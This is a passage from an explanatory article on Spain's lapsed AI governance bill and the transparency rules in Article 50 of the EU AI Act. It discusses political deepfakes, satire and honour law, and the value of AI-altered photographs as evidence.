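In August, a dossier by the Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), still described the bill as awaiting a report from the Economy committee. Parliament was dissolved in October, so the bill almost certainly lapsed. By the ministry's reasoning, this means that in December 2026 Article 50 applies, but AESIA has no Spanish statute under which to fine anyone who ignores it.

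### A party's AI video of a rival

An AI video by the People's Party, Spain's main conservative party, came up at the March 2025 press conference on the draft law. As a simplified example of how the rules would apply, suppose a party posts an AI video of a rival leader on a tropical beach, laughing and counting banknotes.

The party is using AI for its work, so the exception for personal use does not apply. What it must disclose depends on whether the video would pass as authentic. If the leader is an obvious cartoon, the video is not a deepfake under the AI Act and the party does not have to disclose anything. If the leader looks real but the scene is plainly a joke, the lighter rule for satire applies, and a line in the caption or credits should be enough. If the video looks like leaked footage, the party must show a clear notice from the moment people first see the video. The company that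 made the generator must mark the file in all three cases.

The rival could also sue under Organic Law 1/1982, on honour, privacy and image. That law allows caricatures of people in public office, within the limits of social custom, and the Constitution protects even harsh political criticism. The beach scene would probably be safe if viewers took it as a comment on the leader's attitude to public money. A realistic video of the leader taking a bribe from a named businessman would be much riskier, because it alleges a fact. Adding a small "made with AI" notice would not necessarily make that video lawful, and a harmless parody would not become an attack on someone's honour because its maker forgot the notice.

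Nudity makes the case harder. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered a painting that put newspaper photographs of politicians' faces on naked painted bodies in sexual poses. It ruled by four votes to three that an Austrian ban on exhibiting the work violated freedom of expression. Part of its reasoning was that the picture was obviously unreal, which would not be true of a photorealistic deepfake.

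The minutes contain no view from Adsuara on deepfakes of politicians, but Aníbal Astobiza warned the Council that people would use AI to impersonate others in elections. The journalism scholar Raúl Magallón (2025) argues that political actors use fiction and memes as an alternative to facts and critical journalism. A video of that kind can influence people who know it is fake, so labels may do little about some of this material.

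### Images as evidence and the risk of censorship

Adsuara was more worried about genuine photographs. He pointed out that the latest phones can retouch a picture, or generate parts of it, as someone takes it. According to the minutes, he called this a real challenge to the value of images as evidence in court and as information in the media.

Article 50 only partly meets that challenge. A phone that brightens a face may fall under the exception for standard editing, but one that adds a person to the scene should have to mark the result. Older programs and dishonest users will leave no mark, so a judge cannot assume that an unmarked picture is genuine and still has to ask who took it, where the original file is and whether anything else supports it. Another danger is that a politician caught on a real recording can now say that AI made it.

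The minutes do not record how Adsuara thought altered photographs would lead to the censorship he feared. Once nobody can trust a picture, people may want an authority to decide which ones are true. The AI-origin label avoids most of this danger because people must disclose how they made an image but remain free to publish it. The danger is greater when an official has to decide whether an opposition party's video is "evidently" satirical. Under the bill, that official would have worked for AESIA, an agency attached to a government ministry, and the fine could have reached 7.5 million euros. Adsuara's preference for a jury outside the government is most persuasive in such cases.
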